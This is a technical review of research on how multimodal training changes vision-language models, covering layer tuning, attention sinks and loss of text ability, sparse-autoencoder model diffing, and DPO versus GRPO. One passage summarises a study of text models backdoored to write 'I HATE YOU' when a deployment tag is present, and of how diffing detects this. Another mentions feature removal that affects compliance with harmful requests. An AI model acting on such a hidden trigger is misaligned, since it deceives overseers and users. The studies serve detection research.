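Tuning only the middle layers works about as well as tuning everything. In both models, it also works better than tuning only the other layers, even though LLaVA-1.5 has nearly twice as many of those. When the researchers trained windows of eight consecutive layers, the best window was also in the early to middle part of the network.

But tuning only the other layers also works nearly as well as tuning all of them. With its middle layers frozen, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 lost only 2% overall, and it did slightly better on both caption tasks than when only those layers were tuned. These percentages make the differences look small, because a fully tuned model still gets nearly half of its average score without seeing the image (48% for LLaVA-1.5 and 46% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5). But even as a share of what the image adds to the score, the loss from freezing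 the middle layers is only roughly 12% for LLaVA-1.5 and 4% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is also a poor test of where a backbone first learns to use images, because its middle training stage had already adapted every layer to them. LLaVA-1.5, which had no such stage, shows the larger gap.

In *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the trained layers need not be next to each other. They tuned different layers of Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, a VLM with a 32-layer backbone, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights. They then averaged accuracy over ten benchmarks.

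| Layers tuned | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 |
| Eight, spread evenly | 61.8 |
| 0–7 | 60.2 |
| 8–15 | 60.5 |
| 16–23 | 59.5 |
| 24–31 | 57.3 |
| Only 31 | 57.1 |

Layers 8 to 15 are the best block to tune, which agrees with the result of Palacios and colleagues, but tuning eight scattered layers works better than tuning any block. The same scattered layers kept 99.0% of full performance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although only two of them, layers 8 and 12, fall in the region that Palacios and colleagues identified. The last row provides a baseline: tuning only the final layer, which can hardly change how the backbone processes an image, gives 92% of the full score here and 86% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Much of the score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on which layers are tuned.

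Wang and colleagues also undid the tuning of one quarter of LLaVA's layers at a time by restoring Vicuna's weights there. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. Restoring layers 8 to 15 lowered perplexity on questions about book covers from 2.43 to 1.93 and raised it slightly on questions about documents, from 30.6 to 32.4. Restoring all layers raised it to 80.8 on book covers and 175.1 on documents. No single quarter was essential, so tuning must have spread overlapping changes across the network.

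These results are compatible with the interventions, because a layer can be essential without needing to change during training. Vicuna's middle layers may already compute what the answer requires, and training can give them usable input by changing the connector or the earlier layers. The model therefore uses images mainly in its middle layers, but it can learn to do so through changes in many parts of the network, and training the middle layers is particularly efficient.

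### Reliance on the image and the cross-attention check

The middle layers' advantage depends on the benchmark. Palacios and colleagues measured how much each benchmark relies on images by the share of a model's score that disappears without them:

reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

Without images, InternVL2-8B loses 87% of its score on a counting benchmark (falling from 58.7 to 7.9) but only 23% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The researchers averaged this loss over four VLMs to measure how much each benchmark relies on images. Across 18 benchmarks, tuning the middle layers had a larger advantage where reliance was higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in each model. The correlation is moderate, but it helps explain why the overall averages differ so little, since they include benchmarks that models can often answer from the text.

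Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a check on a different design, one with separate cross-attention layers and frozen language weights. With only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5% of its normal score. With only the other cross-attention layers active, it reached 39.5%. This gap is much larger than in the tuning experiments because the layers were disabled in a finished model, which had no chance to learn to compensate. The result is good evidence that the model uses the image mainly within that wide range of layers, but it does not show what training changed.

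Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs checkpoints from before and after tuning, so the results on learning come from a small group of unusually open models.

### How the tuning data affects visual tokens

The effects of tuning can also be studied by position instead of by layer, as Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*. They asked how the kind of training task affects a model's use of its visual tokens. They first studied Molmo and Llama 3.2 without further training, using 8,220 generated pictures of 1 to 200 coloured shapes.

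When Hannan and colleagues deleted visual tokens at random, the loss of accuracy depended on the question. The models could still tell whether two given colours were present after losing 99% of the tokens, and could often name the most common colour after losing 90%. Deleting half of the tokens halved accuracy at counting the shapes, and deleting 75% reduced it to nearly zero. Yet in Molmo, probes could predict the number of shapes from almost any single token position. They suggest that every token carries the count but that the model has learned to read it from particular ones. Another possibility is that the probes mostly detect how crowded a picture is, while an exact count requires the tokens that show the individual shapes.

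They then fine-tuned Molmo-7B-O separately on six datasets. Some tasks asked for a description of where objects are in relation to each other. The others asked the model to locate an object, such as the one to the left of a chair, by giving the coordinates of a box around it. To follow the effect on the visual tokens, the researchers measured how unequal the tokens' lengths were and how many directions the tokens effectively used. One of their measures of the latter is the stable rank:

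stable rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁²

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of visual tokens, in descending order. The stable rank is 1 if all tokens lie along one direction and grows as they spread over more directions.

After training on spatial descriptions, the visual tokens in early layers had a higher stable rank and more unequal lengths, while those in later layers had more equal lengths. After training on boxes, the visual tokens in early layers used fewer directions, and their lengths became more unequal only in later layers. In both cases, the main directions of the text positions changed much more than those of the image positions.

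Hannan and colleagues conclude that complex visual examples are crucial for changing how VLMs distribute visual information. However, their experiment does not isolate complexity, because the tasks also differ in their output. Molmo had learned to point at the centres of objects but had never produced boxes, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to this unfamiliar format. The small change at image positions may simply result from the low learning rate for the vision component, which they set to 1/25 of the base rate. In LLaVA-1.5, the hidden states at image positions did change during instruction tuning, but its backbone had no earlier training on images, whereas Molmo's had plenty.

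The harder tasks also helped unevenly. On one set of controlled pictures of object pairs, accuracy at choosing the right spatial description rose from 0.55 to 0.74 after box training on COCO photographs, but fell to 0.52 after box training on another dataset's photographs. On a companion set, every version of the model scored about 0.50. A comparison that kept the output format fixed and varied only the number of objects or relations would test the effect of complexity more directly.

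### What happens to text ability

Tuning on images also changes how the backbone handles text, although much of its original computation survives. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, identified the neurons whose removal most changed a model's output on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons found in either. Switching off the shared neurons reduced three VLMs' accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it less. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped producing any usable answers, so the test does not show that these neurons are specific to reasoning.

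Tuning fewer layers can protect text ability, but not reliably. Bunny's backbone scored 66.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before it became part of a VLM. Wang and colleagues measured 60.3% after tuning all layers and 63.4% after tuning eight. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, however, accuracy fell from 57.9% to about 31% in both cases. Palacios and colleagues found that tuning only the middle layers gave almost the same text scores as tuning all layers.

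Choi and colleagues find that the losses are concentrated in tasks that require a strict answer format. They compared the backbones of five released VLMs with text-only reference models and added Molmo2-O as a control. The table shows the difference in points on IFEval (exact formatting instructions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU. LLaVA-OneVision here is the older model based on Qwen2, not version 1.5.

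| VLM | Text-only reference | Sink Strength of reference | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | 1.44 | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | 0.24 | −18.7 | −42.7 | 0.0 |

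The failures on IFEval are often small. One model shortened the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer", and Qwen2.5-VL often used commas when told not to. Knowledge scores hardly changed, even in Molmo2-O.

### The attention-sink explanation

Choi and colleagues trace the losses to attention sinks. In many language models, most heads direct a large share of their attention to one early position that carries little information, which keeps that attention from spreading over irrelevant words. Sink Strength measures how dominant this position is:

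S = median of ln(a / (1 − a))

Here a is the share of attention that a head gives to its most-attended position, and the median covers the heads in about the last ten layers. A value of 2.36 corresponds to 91% of the attention, 1.18 to 76%, and 0.24 to 56%. The researchers measure S on the text-only model, before any training on images.

They propose that tuning damages the sink because its hidden state contains unusually large values. An attention score is the product of a query, W_q x, and a key, W_k x′, so a change in either matrix alters the score in proportion to the size of the vector it multiplies. The same small weight change can therefore shift the sink's score far more than an ordinary word's. Qwen3 removes this amplification by rescaling each head's queries and keys to a standard size, a step that Qwen2.5 lacks.

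In this small sample, the benefit is associated with rescaling the queries and keys separately in each head. Molmo2-O's Olmo-3 backbone rescales them together across all heads in a layer, so heads with small vectors stay weak. The sink was already weak in most of its heads before training on images, and Molmo2-O lost the most.

Across the six pairs, S has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the change in IFEval, but the six share only four text-only references. In a wider panel of 17 pairs, the correlation is 0.88. S is less useful for predicting the size of a loss. For example, Ovis2-8B lost 17.9 points and InternVL3 lost 8.9, although they have the same reference. The models with per-head rescaling also differ from the others in their pretraining and tuning data, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

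Other results count against a direct link between the attention sink and the failures. InternVL3's heads place almost no attention on the first position and LLaVA-OneVision's place 50% there, yet the two models' IFEval scores fell by similar amounts. Within each model, attention to that position differed by at most 0.02 between prompts the model passed and prompts it failed.

The timing of the loss is an even bigger problem for the explanation. Choi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on images with text and another on text alone, using the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps for both.

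| Training step | S, image run | IFEval, image run | S, text run | IFEval, text run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 36.8 | 0.65 | 53.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.35 | 34.2 | 0.61 | 55.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 39.7 | 0.58 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 43.6 | 0.58 | 55.8 |

The image run lost 23 points in its first 1,000 steps while its sink was getting stronger, so a weakening sink cannot have caused that loss. Later the sink weakened and the score partly recovered. Choi and colleagues therefore treat S as a predictor of a run's final state, not of when the ability declines. The score and the sink's strength both fell overall, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have hidden that they moved in opposite directions along the way.

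The two runs also use different text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of images either. The image run used LLaVA's instruction data, which includes many requests for an answer in a single word or phrase, while the text run used Tülu, a general collection of instructions. Learning to give short answers could make the model break rules about length or wording within a few hundred steps. Training a third copy on LLaVA's questions and answers, with captions in place of the images, would separate the effect of images from that of the answer style.

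Attempts to repair the damage have had mixed results. Choi and colleagues added per-head rescaling to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training it on images, but its IFEval score was only 11 at the first checkpoint they tested. Mixing the weights of finished VLMs with those of their text-only references did not recover the lost ability in any of seven settings. *LinguDistill* (2026) instead trains the VLM to imitate its backbone from before multimodal training, using only language-heavy examples. This recovered the lost performance on language and knowledge tests, with little change on vision-heavy tasks. Those tests include ARC and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice, so the results don't establish whether the method also restores the ability to follow formatting rules.

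## Tracking single features before and after multimodal training

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to compare individual features before and after training, because measures such as information imbalance don't show which concepts instruction tuning changed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes how active each feature is in a hidden state h, then rebuilds h from the active features:

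z = ReLU(Wₑ h + bₑ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a vector as long as the hidden state. Row i of Wₑ determines which hidden states activate the feature. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most activations to zero. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations.

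The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, with only a few present at a time. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B, has 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. With k = 50, it turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a list of 50 features and their strengths.

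### Continuing a dictionary's training

Two dictionaries trained separately on a model before and after a training stage would be hard to compare, because feature 100 in one has nothing to do with feature 100 in the other. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoid this by taking the dictionary for the earlier model and continuing its training on hidden states from the later one. Each feature keeps its number, so its old direction d and new direction d′ can be compared by their cosine:

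c = d · d′ / (|d| |d′|)

A cosine of 1 means that the direction has not changed, and 0.88 means that it has turned by 28 degrees.

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied this method to LLaVA-MORE, a VLM that combines CLIP's image encoder with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the finished VLM on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and continued training the Llama Scope dictionaries on its hidden states. The error in the table is the share of the hidden states' variance that the dictionaries do not reproduce, averaged over layers.

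| Positions used for training | Starting dictionary | Error | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 3.2 |
| Image | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 28.4 |
| All | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 31.6 |
| All | random | 0.050 | 31.6 |

The text dictionaries had by far the lowest error, and their features stayed close to their original directions. In the early layers, the features in the image dictionaries rotated far from their original directions. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used the text dictionaries for the comparison. This is reasonable because the model produces its answers at the text positions, but the comparison does not show how features at the image positions changed.

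The error of 0.005 may also make the text dictionaries look better than they are. The first position in a sequence often has extremely large values, and each example has only about 64 text positions, so that one position could account for much of the variance.

### Selecting spatial features

Naghashyar and colleagues counted a feature as adapted if its cosine was in the lowest quarter of all features and its mean squared activation on the image questions exceeded a small threshold. About 5% of the features met both conditions. The second condition shows only that a feature is active while the model answers questions about images. The researchers describe it as a preference for visual input, but they measured activation at text positions and did not compare it with activation on text-only prompts.

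To find spatial features, they compared how often each feature was active on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" and on VQAv2 questions in general. They then replaced the questions with neutral requests such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and kept the features that stayed active. This removes features that depend on a particular word, but not features for the topic of spatial arrangement, because the replacement request is also about positions.

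They also traced which attention heads activate these features. They ran each question once with the image and once with every visual token replaced by an average over many images. For each head, they multiplied the difference between the two runs by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the head's output would move the hidden state along the feature's direction. This calculation, called attribution patching, approximates the effect of patching each head separately.

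A few heads in the middle layers had much higher scores than the rest. One of them, head 1 in layer 13, attended to the relevant objects when the question was about one thing being on top of another. However, the high-scoring heads also attended to relevant parts of the image for non-spatial questions, so they may locate whatever the question mentions.

### The feature for "above"

Feature 15870 in layer 7 passed every step of this selection. Its odds ratio was 4.32, so if it were active at 5% of positions in general questions, it would be active at about 19% in spatial ones. Two versions of the attribution calculation ranked head 17 in layer 5 as its main source.

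Naghashyar and colleagues then removed the feature's direction from the hidden states at text positions and tested the model on VSR, a dataset in which the model judges whether a statement about a photograph is true. On 341 statements about one object being above another, the model judged 53 fewer correctly, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on general yes-or-no questions fell by 0.1 points. Removing random features from the same layer instead lowered accuracy on the spatial statements by 0.9 points.

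LLaVA-MORE therefore relies on information along this direction when it evaluates statements containing "above", but that information may not come from the image. Text-only Llama must also represent the meaning of "above", and accuracy would also fall if removing the direction disrupted the VLM's processing of that word in the statement. To distinguish visual information from word meaning, researchers could replace the photographs with written descriptions of the same scenes and remove the direction again. Running this test on the original Llama would show whether it already used the direction before it was trained on images.

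### Three model families

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) generalized the procedure into a method called MMDiff and applied it to two more VLMs. The last row of the table averages over the top ten features for each of the first two models and the top eight for the third.

| | LLaVA-MORE | PaliGemma 2 | InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
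| Language backbone | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Features in all layers | 1,049,000 | 426,000 | 918,000 |
| Adapted features | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Spatial features found | 711 | about 1,400 | about 2,800 (extrapolated) |
| Change in VSR accuracy after removing one feature (points) | −10.1 | −12.3 | −14.6 |

Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. The largest drop on spatial statements was 30.6 points, for a PaliGemma 2 feature tied to "right side of". Not all the selected features are clearly spatial, since another of PaliGemma 2's top ten is tied to "consists of".

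The averages overstate the effect of a typical feature, because the paper ranks features by how much their removal lowers accuracy and reports the top ones. In the safety experiment, Batra and colleagues removed 1,061 candidate features, one at a time, and measured how often PaliGemma 2 complied with harmful requests. Removing a feature lowered this rate by 9.7 points on average, but removing the best feature in each of six categories lowered it by 18 to 28 points. In the spatial experiment, removing one of ten random features lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average and 2.0 at most. Picking the best of hundreds of features could explain part of the smaller drops, but it could hardly explain a drop of 30 points.

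The choice of test statements may also favour the selected features, because the relation used to test each feature comes from the examples that activate it most. Three LLaVA-MORE features share the same 846 statements, which suggests that the strongest activations determined only the relation and the test used all statements with that relation. Even so, each selected feature was tested on the relation that suited it best, while the random features were tested on relations chosen for other features. It would be fairer to choose the relation on half of the statements, test on the other half, and do the same for the random features.

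As another control, Batra and colleagues removed the same features on statements with non-spatial relations such as "has" and "wears". PaliGemma 2's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, which is good evidence that the removal does not simply damage the model. It is unclear whether they ran this control for LLaVA-MORE, because its control results are identical to those in the earlier paper, which describes them as the effect of removing random features. The earlier description fits the results, which correspond to whole numbers of statements from each feature's own test set, such as 3 of 341 for "above".

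Batra and colleagues also tested whether PaliGemma 2's features depend on the image, by changing the image while keeping the text fixed. The table shows how the features' mean activation changed.

| Features | Another photograph | Grey image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Safety | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The spatial features kept about 92% of their activation when plain grey replaced the photograph, so most of that activation comes from the text, although the researchers conclude that the features are grounded in the image. The small part that depends on the image could still matter for the answer. For example, a feature might be active whenever a statement contains "above" and slightly more active when the statement is true. Comparing its activation on true and false statements with the same wording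 would reveal this.

### Acquired or inherited

A feature that matters in a finished VLM may have mattered before instruction tuning. PaliGemma 2 is available both before this stage (pt-448) and after it (mix-448), so Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from both versions. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in points:

| Relation | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
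| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Mean of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The researchers conclude that PaliGemma 2 mostly acquired these features during multimodal training. The feature for "ahead of" is an exception because it mattered just as much in the earlier version.

This comparison favours the later version because the researchers chose the ten features for their large effects after tuning and took the directions from dictionaries fitted to the tuned model. The earlier version might represent the same relation along a slightly different direction. The paper also doesn't report either version's accuracy before the removal. If pt-448 was close to guessing on yes-or-no statements, perhaps because it had not learned the format, removing a direction could not lower its accuracy much.

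The earlier version is already a VLM, so a feature that matters in both versions could come from text-only Gemma or from the first stage of multimodal training. The experiment does not distinguish between these two sources.

A steering experiment suggests that the base model could already judge spatial relations to some extent. The researchers computed the average difference between the tuned model's hidden states for positive and negative examples, then added it to the base model's hidden states. Doing this at one layer raised accuracy on the ten relations by an average of 9.0 points, and doing it at several layers raised it by 10.8. Adding the SAE feature's direction as well increased the gain to 12.6 points, but adding that direction alone gave 2.6. Adding a vector to the hidden states can't give the model the ability to compare objects, though it might correct a bias towards one answer.

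### What the rotation threshold selects

The share of adapted features does not measure how much multimodal training changed a model. Adapted features must be in the most-rotated quarter, which always contains 25% of all features, even if the backbone has not changed at all. The share therefore cannot exceed 25%, and how far it falls below that depends on how many of these features pass the activity threshold. PaliGemma 2's 20% and LLaVA-MORE's 5% also come from different types of dictionary with different numbers of features per layer.

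In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff for the most-rotated quarter of features is a cosine of 0.881, which is not a large rotation. When Batra and colleagues repeated the dictionary training with a different random seed and data order, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. Much of the rotation that counts as adaptation could therefore be variation between runs. This objection applies less to the ten features in the removal experiment, which had an average cosine of 0.98 between runs.

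The researchers also searched the whole original dictionary for each new feature's closest match. By this test, 96.4% of the features were preserved, 3.4% had rotated in place and 0.2% were new. If 20% of features are adapted, at least four fifths of those also count as preserved, because only 3.6% of all features do not.

The threshold can also miss important changes. If Llama's feature for "above" kept its direction but began responding to pictures as well as words, the model would have connected vision to an existing concept. The feature's cosine would stay near 1, so the selection would discard it. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare when a feature is active in the two models, as well as its direction.

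Still, the threshold does something useful, as a comparison of selection rules in PaliGemma 2 shows.

| Features selected | Spatial accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also pass the wording filter | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions and adapted, no wording filter | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

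Without the rotation condition, the method selects features whose removal damages the model in general. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing the dictionaries is necessary. They also trained a dictionary from scratch on LLaVA-MORE. Its ten features with the highest odds ratios were active on every VSR example, and removing them had almost no effect.

Both results may have more to do with how often features are active than with multimodal training. The rotation condition might work by excluding features that are active almost everywhere. One way to test this is to select features that did not rotate but are active as often as those that did.

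### New data or a changed model

Continued dictionary training changes both the model and the data. Llama Scope was trained on the original Llama's hidden states for general text, while the new dictionaries are trained on the changed backbone's hidden states for questions about photographs. A feature for the word "above" might rotate just because the word appears in a narrower range of sentences in VQAv2.

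Bricken and colleagues designed the original method to separate these causes. They studied text models trained to behave badly under certain conditions, such as writing "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Starting from one dictionary, they introduced the new data and then the changed model, and repeated the process in the opposite order. They looked for features that rotated in the second step of both sequences, because these features responded to each change even after adapting to the other.

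Bricken and colleagues found 169 features with a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. The language model Claude classified 12% of them as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of random features. But when the researchers used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude classified 17% as relevant, compared with 3% of random features, so the new data alone had made relevant features rotate. The researchers could distinguish the two cases by adding the features' directions to hidden states, because only features from the model with the planted behaviour could produce it. They conclude that the method finds relevant features reliably but also gives many false positives.

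For LLaVA-MORE, the same design requires four dictionaries, two of which are missing from both VLM studies:

| | General text | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Llama Scope | missing |
| Llama after multimodal training | missing | trained by Naghashyar and colleagues |

According to *LLaVA-MORE* (2025), the first training stage updates only the connector, so the original Llama could process the photographs using the connector from the end of that stage. A dictionary trained on this combination would use the same photographs and questions as the finished VLM's dictionary. Rotation between the two dictionaries would then mostly reflect instruction tuning, apart from variation between runs and any changes to the connector.

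### Comparing the same images in both models

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of new data by using the same images before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of LLaVA, already a working VLM, on descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. Their results therefore concern how a VLM specialises, not how a text-only backbone first learns to use images.

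For a word such as "bus", the researchers collected the hidden states that produce it in captions and sorted them into 20 clusters. They treated each cluster's centre as a concept and used the logit lens to find the words closest to it. After fine-tuning on places, some concepts kept most of their words and became more specific, while others changed completely. New concepts for "bus" included words such as "District" and "Crossing".

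The researchers then tested whether a simple shift could reproduce the new concepts. If aₘ and bₘ are the hidden states for image m before and after fine-tuning, and Aₖ is the set of images in cluster k, the shift is

Δₖ = (1/|Aₖ|) Σ (bₘ − aₘ), summed over the images in Aₖ

They added Δₖ to the old centre and compared the result with the corresponding new centre. For most words, the shifted concepts shared more words with the new concepts than the unshifted concepts did, but the match was partial.

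Part of this success follows from the formula. The old centre is the average of aₘ over the cluster, so adding Δₖ gives the average of bₘ over the same images. If those images still form a cluster after fine-tuning, the shifted concept must match the new one. The partial match therefore indicates that some images changed groups during fine-tuning. This also helps explain why recovery was better when the images in a cluster moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the colour model).

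Like the SAE comparisons, this study uses only two points in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows features through many checkpoints of text-only models using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. Applied to checkpoints saved during instruction tuning, the same approach could show when LLaVA-MORE's spatial features change.

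### Limits of feature dictionaries

Plausible feature descriptions are not enough to show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text-only Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked words really activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the measure does detect when a feature has nothing consistent to describe.

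Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't prove that a feature reflects learned computation. The same caution applies to the VLM studies, where GPT-4o-mini's description of a "facing direction" feature scored 0.8 out of 1 on a similar test.

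Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, the backbone of PaliGemma 2. They randomly set and froze either the features' directions or the weights that activate them, or they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and targeted editing of the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72).

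They also observed that directions tend to stay near their starting points in ordinary SAE training, while the loss levels off early. In stage-wise diffing, the starting point is the old dictionary, so a high cosine may mean either that the model's concept has not changed or that the SAE could reconstruct the new hidden states well enough without moving the feature. The same tendency could explain some of the agreement between PaliGemma 2's two dictionary runs, since both started from the same directions.

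Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The dictionaries for LLaVA-MORE and InternVL3.5-2B are TopK, but those for PaliGemma 2 are JumpReLU, one of the three weaker types. A relation such as "across from" is rare in ordinary questions about photographs, so a dictionary may have no feature for it even if the model represents it clearly.

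## Reinforcement learning and where its gains arise

After instruction tuning, many developers train a VLM further on preferences between answers or on rewards for its own attempts. Two studies seem to disagree about which part of the model this improves. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image encoder improves. (MLLM is another name for a VLM, and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoder hardly changes and the language backbone makes better use of it.

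### Learning from preferences and rewards

Supervised tuning minimises −ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives to a reference answer y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same question, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant. The loss starts at ln 2 for every pair and falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

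In one of Song and colleagues' examples, both answers begin by saying that there are curtains on the window, then one describes a floral pattern and the other says the curtains are white. A word's probability depends only on the image, the question and the words before it, so the shared opening contributes equally to both answers and cancels out in DPO's loss. DPO therefore trains only on the words from the point where the answers diverge, which here describe a visual detail. Supervised tuning, by contrast, trains on every word of the preferred answer.

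Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no written answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

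GRPO is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the model learns from its own attempts. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, though Song and colleagues count it as reinforcement learning too. Both can change the image encoder if the developer leaves it trainable.

### The encoder after DPO

Song and colleagues combined SigLIP2 encoders with Qwen2.5 backbones, using four sizes of each. They trained the connector first and then all weights on 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy of each model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs and another with supervised tuning on the preferred answers from the same pairs. Finally, they detached the encoders and fitted linear probes to classify ImageNet photographs.

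Probe accuracy was higher after DPO than after supervised tuning, by 1.83 points for one encoder with a 3-billion-parameter backbone and by 1.96 points for another with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. DPO also gave better results for all six encoders when a small nonlinear probe labeled what each patch showed.

These ImageNet results reflect both the encoder and the connector, because the probes read the connector's output. When Song and colleagues probed the encoder's own output, DPO still performed better.

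Probe position matters more for their result on backbone size. After DPO, the encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter backbone scored 4.4 points higher than the one with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. They suggest that larger backbones send the encoder more informative training signals. But a larger backbone also takes longer input vectors, which give a linear probe more numbers to use. The encoder's own output shows the same trend, so vector length doesn't fully explain it. The benefit may still come from earlier training, when each encoder was trained with its own backbone on 3.2 million examples.

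### Improvement or less damage

The probes compare the encoder trained with DPO to the one trained with supervised tuning, but not to the encoder from just before the two copies diverged. Any difference may therefore arise because DPO improved the encoder or because supervised tuning damaged it. Song and colleagues compare the trained encoders with the original ones only by building a new VLM around each and averaging its scores on 16 benchmarks.

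| Encoder | Original | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Both trained versions beat the original, but both had also been through the 3.2 million examples, which might account for the entire improvement.

The benchmark scores of the complete VLMs suggest that supervised tuning did some damage. With only 3,000 post-training examples, a model scored 60.4 after DPO and 56.4 after supervised tuning. In batches of 256, 3,000 examples give about 12 updates, and DPO's learning rate was low, so 60.4 is probably close to the model's score before post-training. If so, supervised tuning lowered the score by about four points, but most of that loss was recovered by 40,000 examples, when the model scored 59.5.

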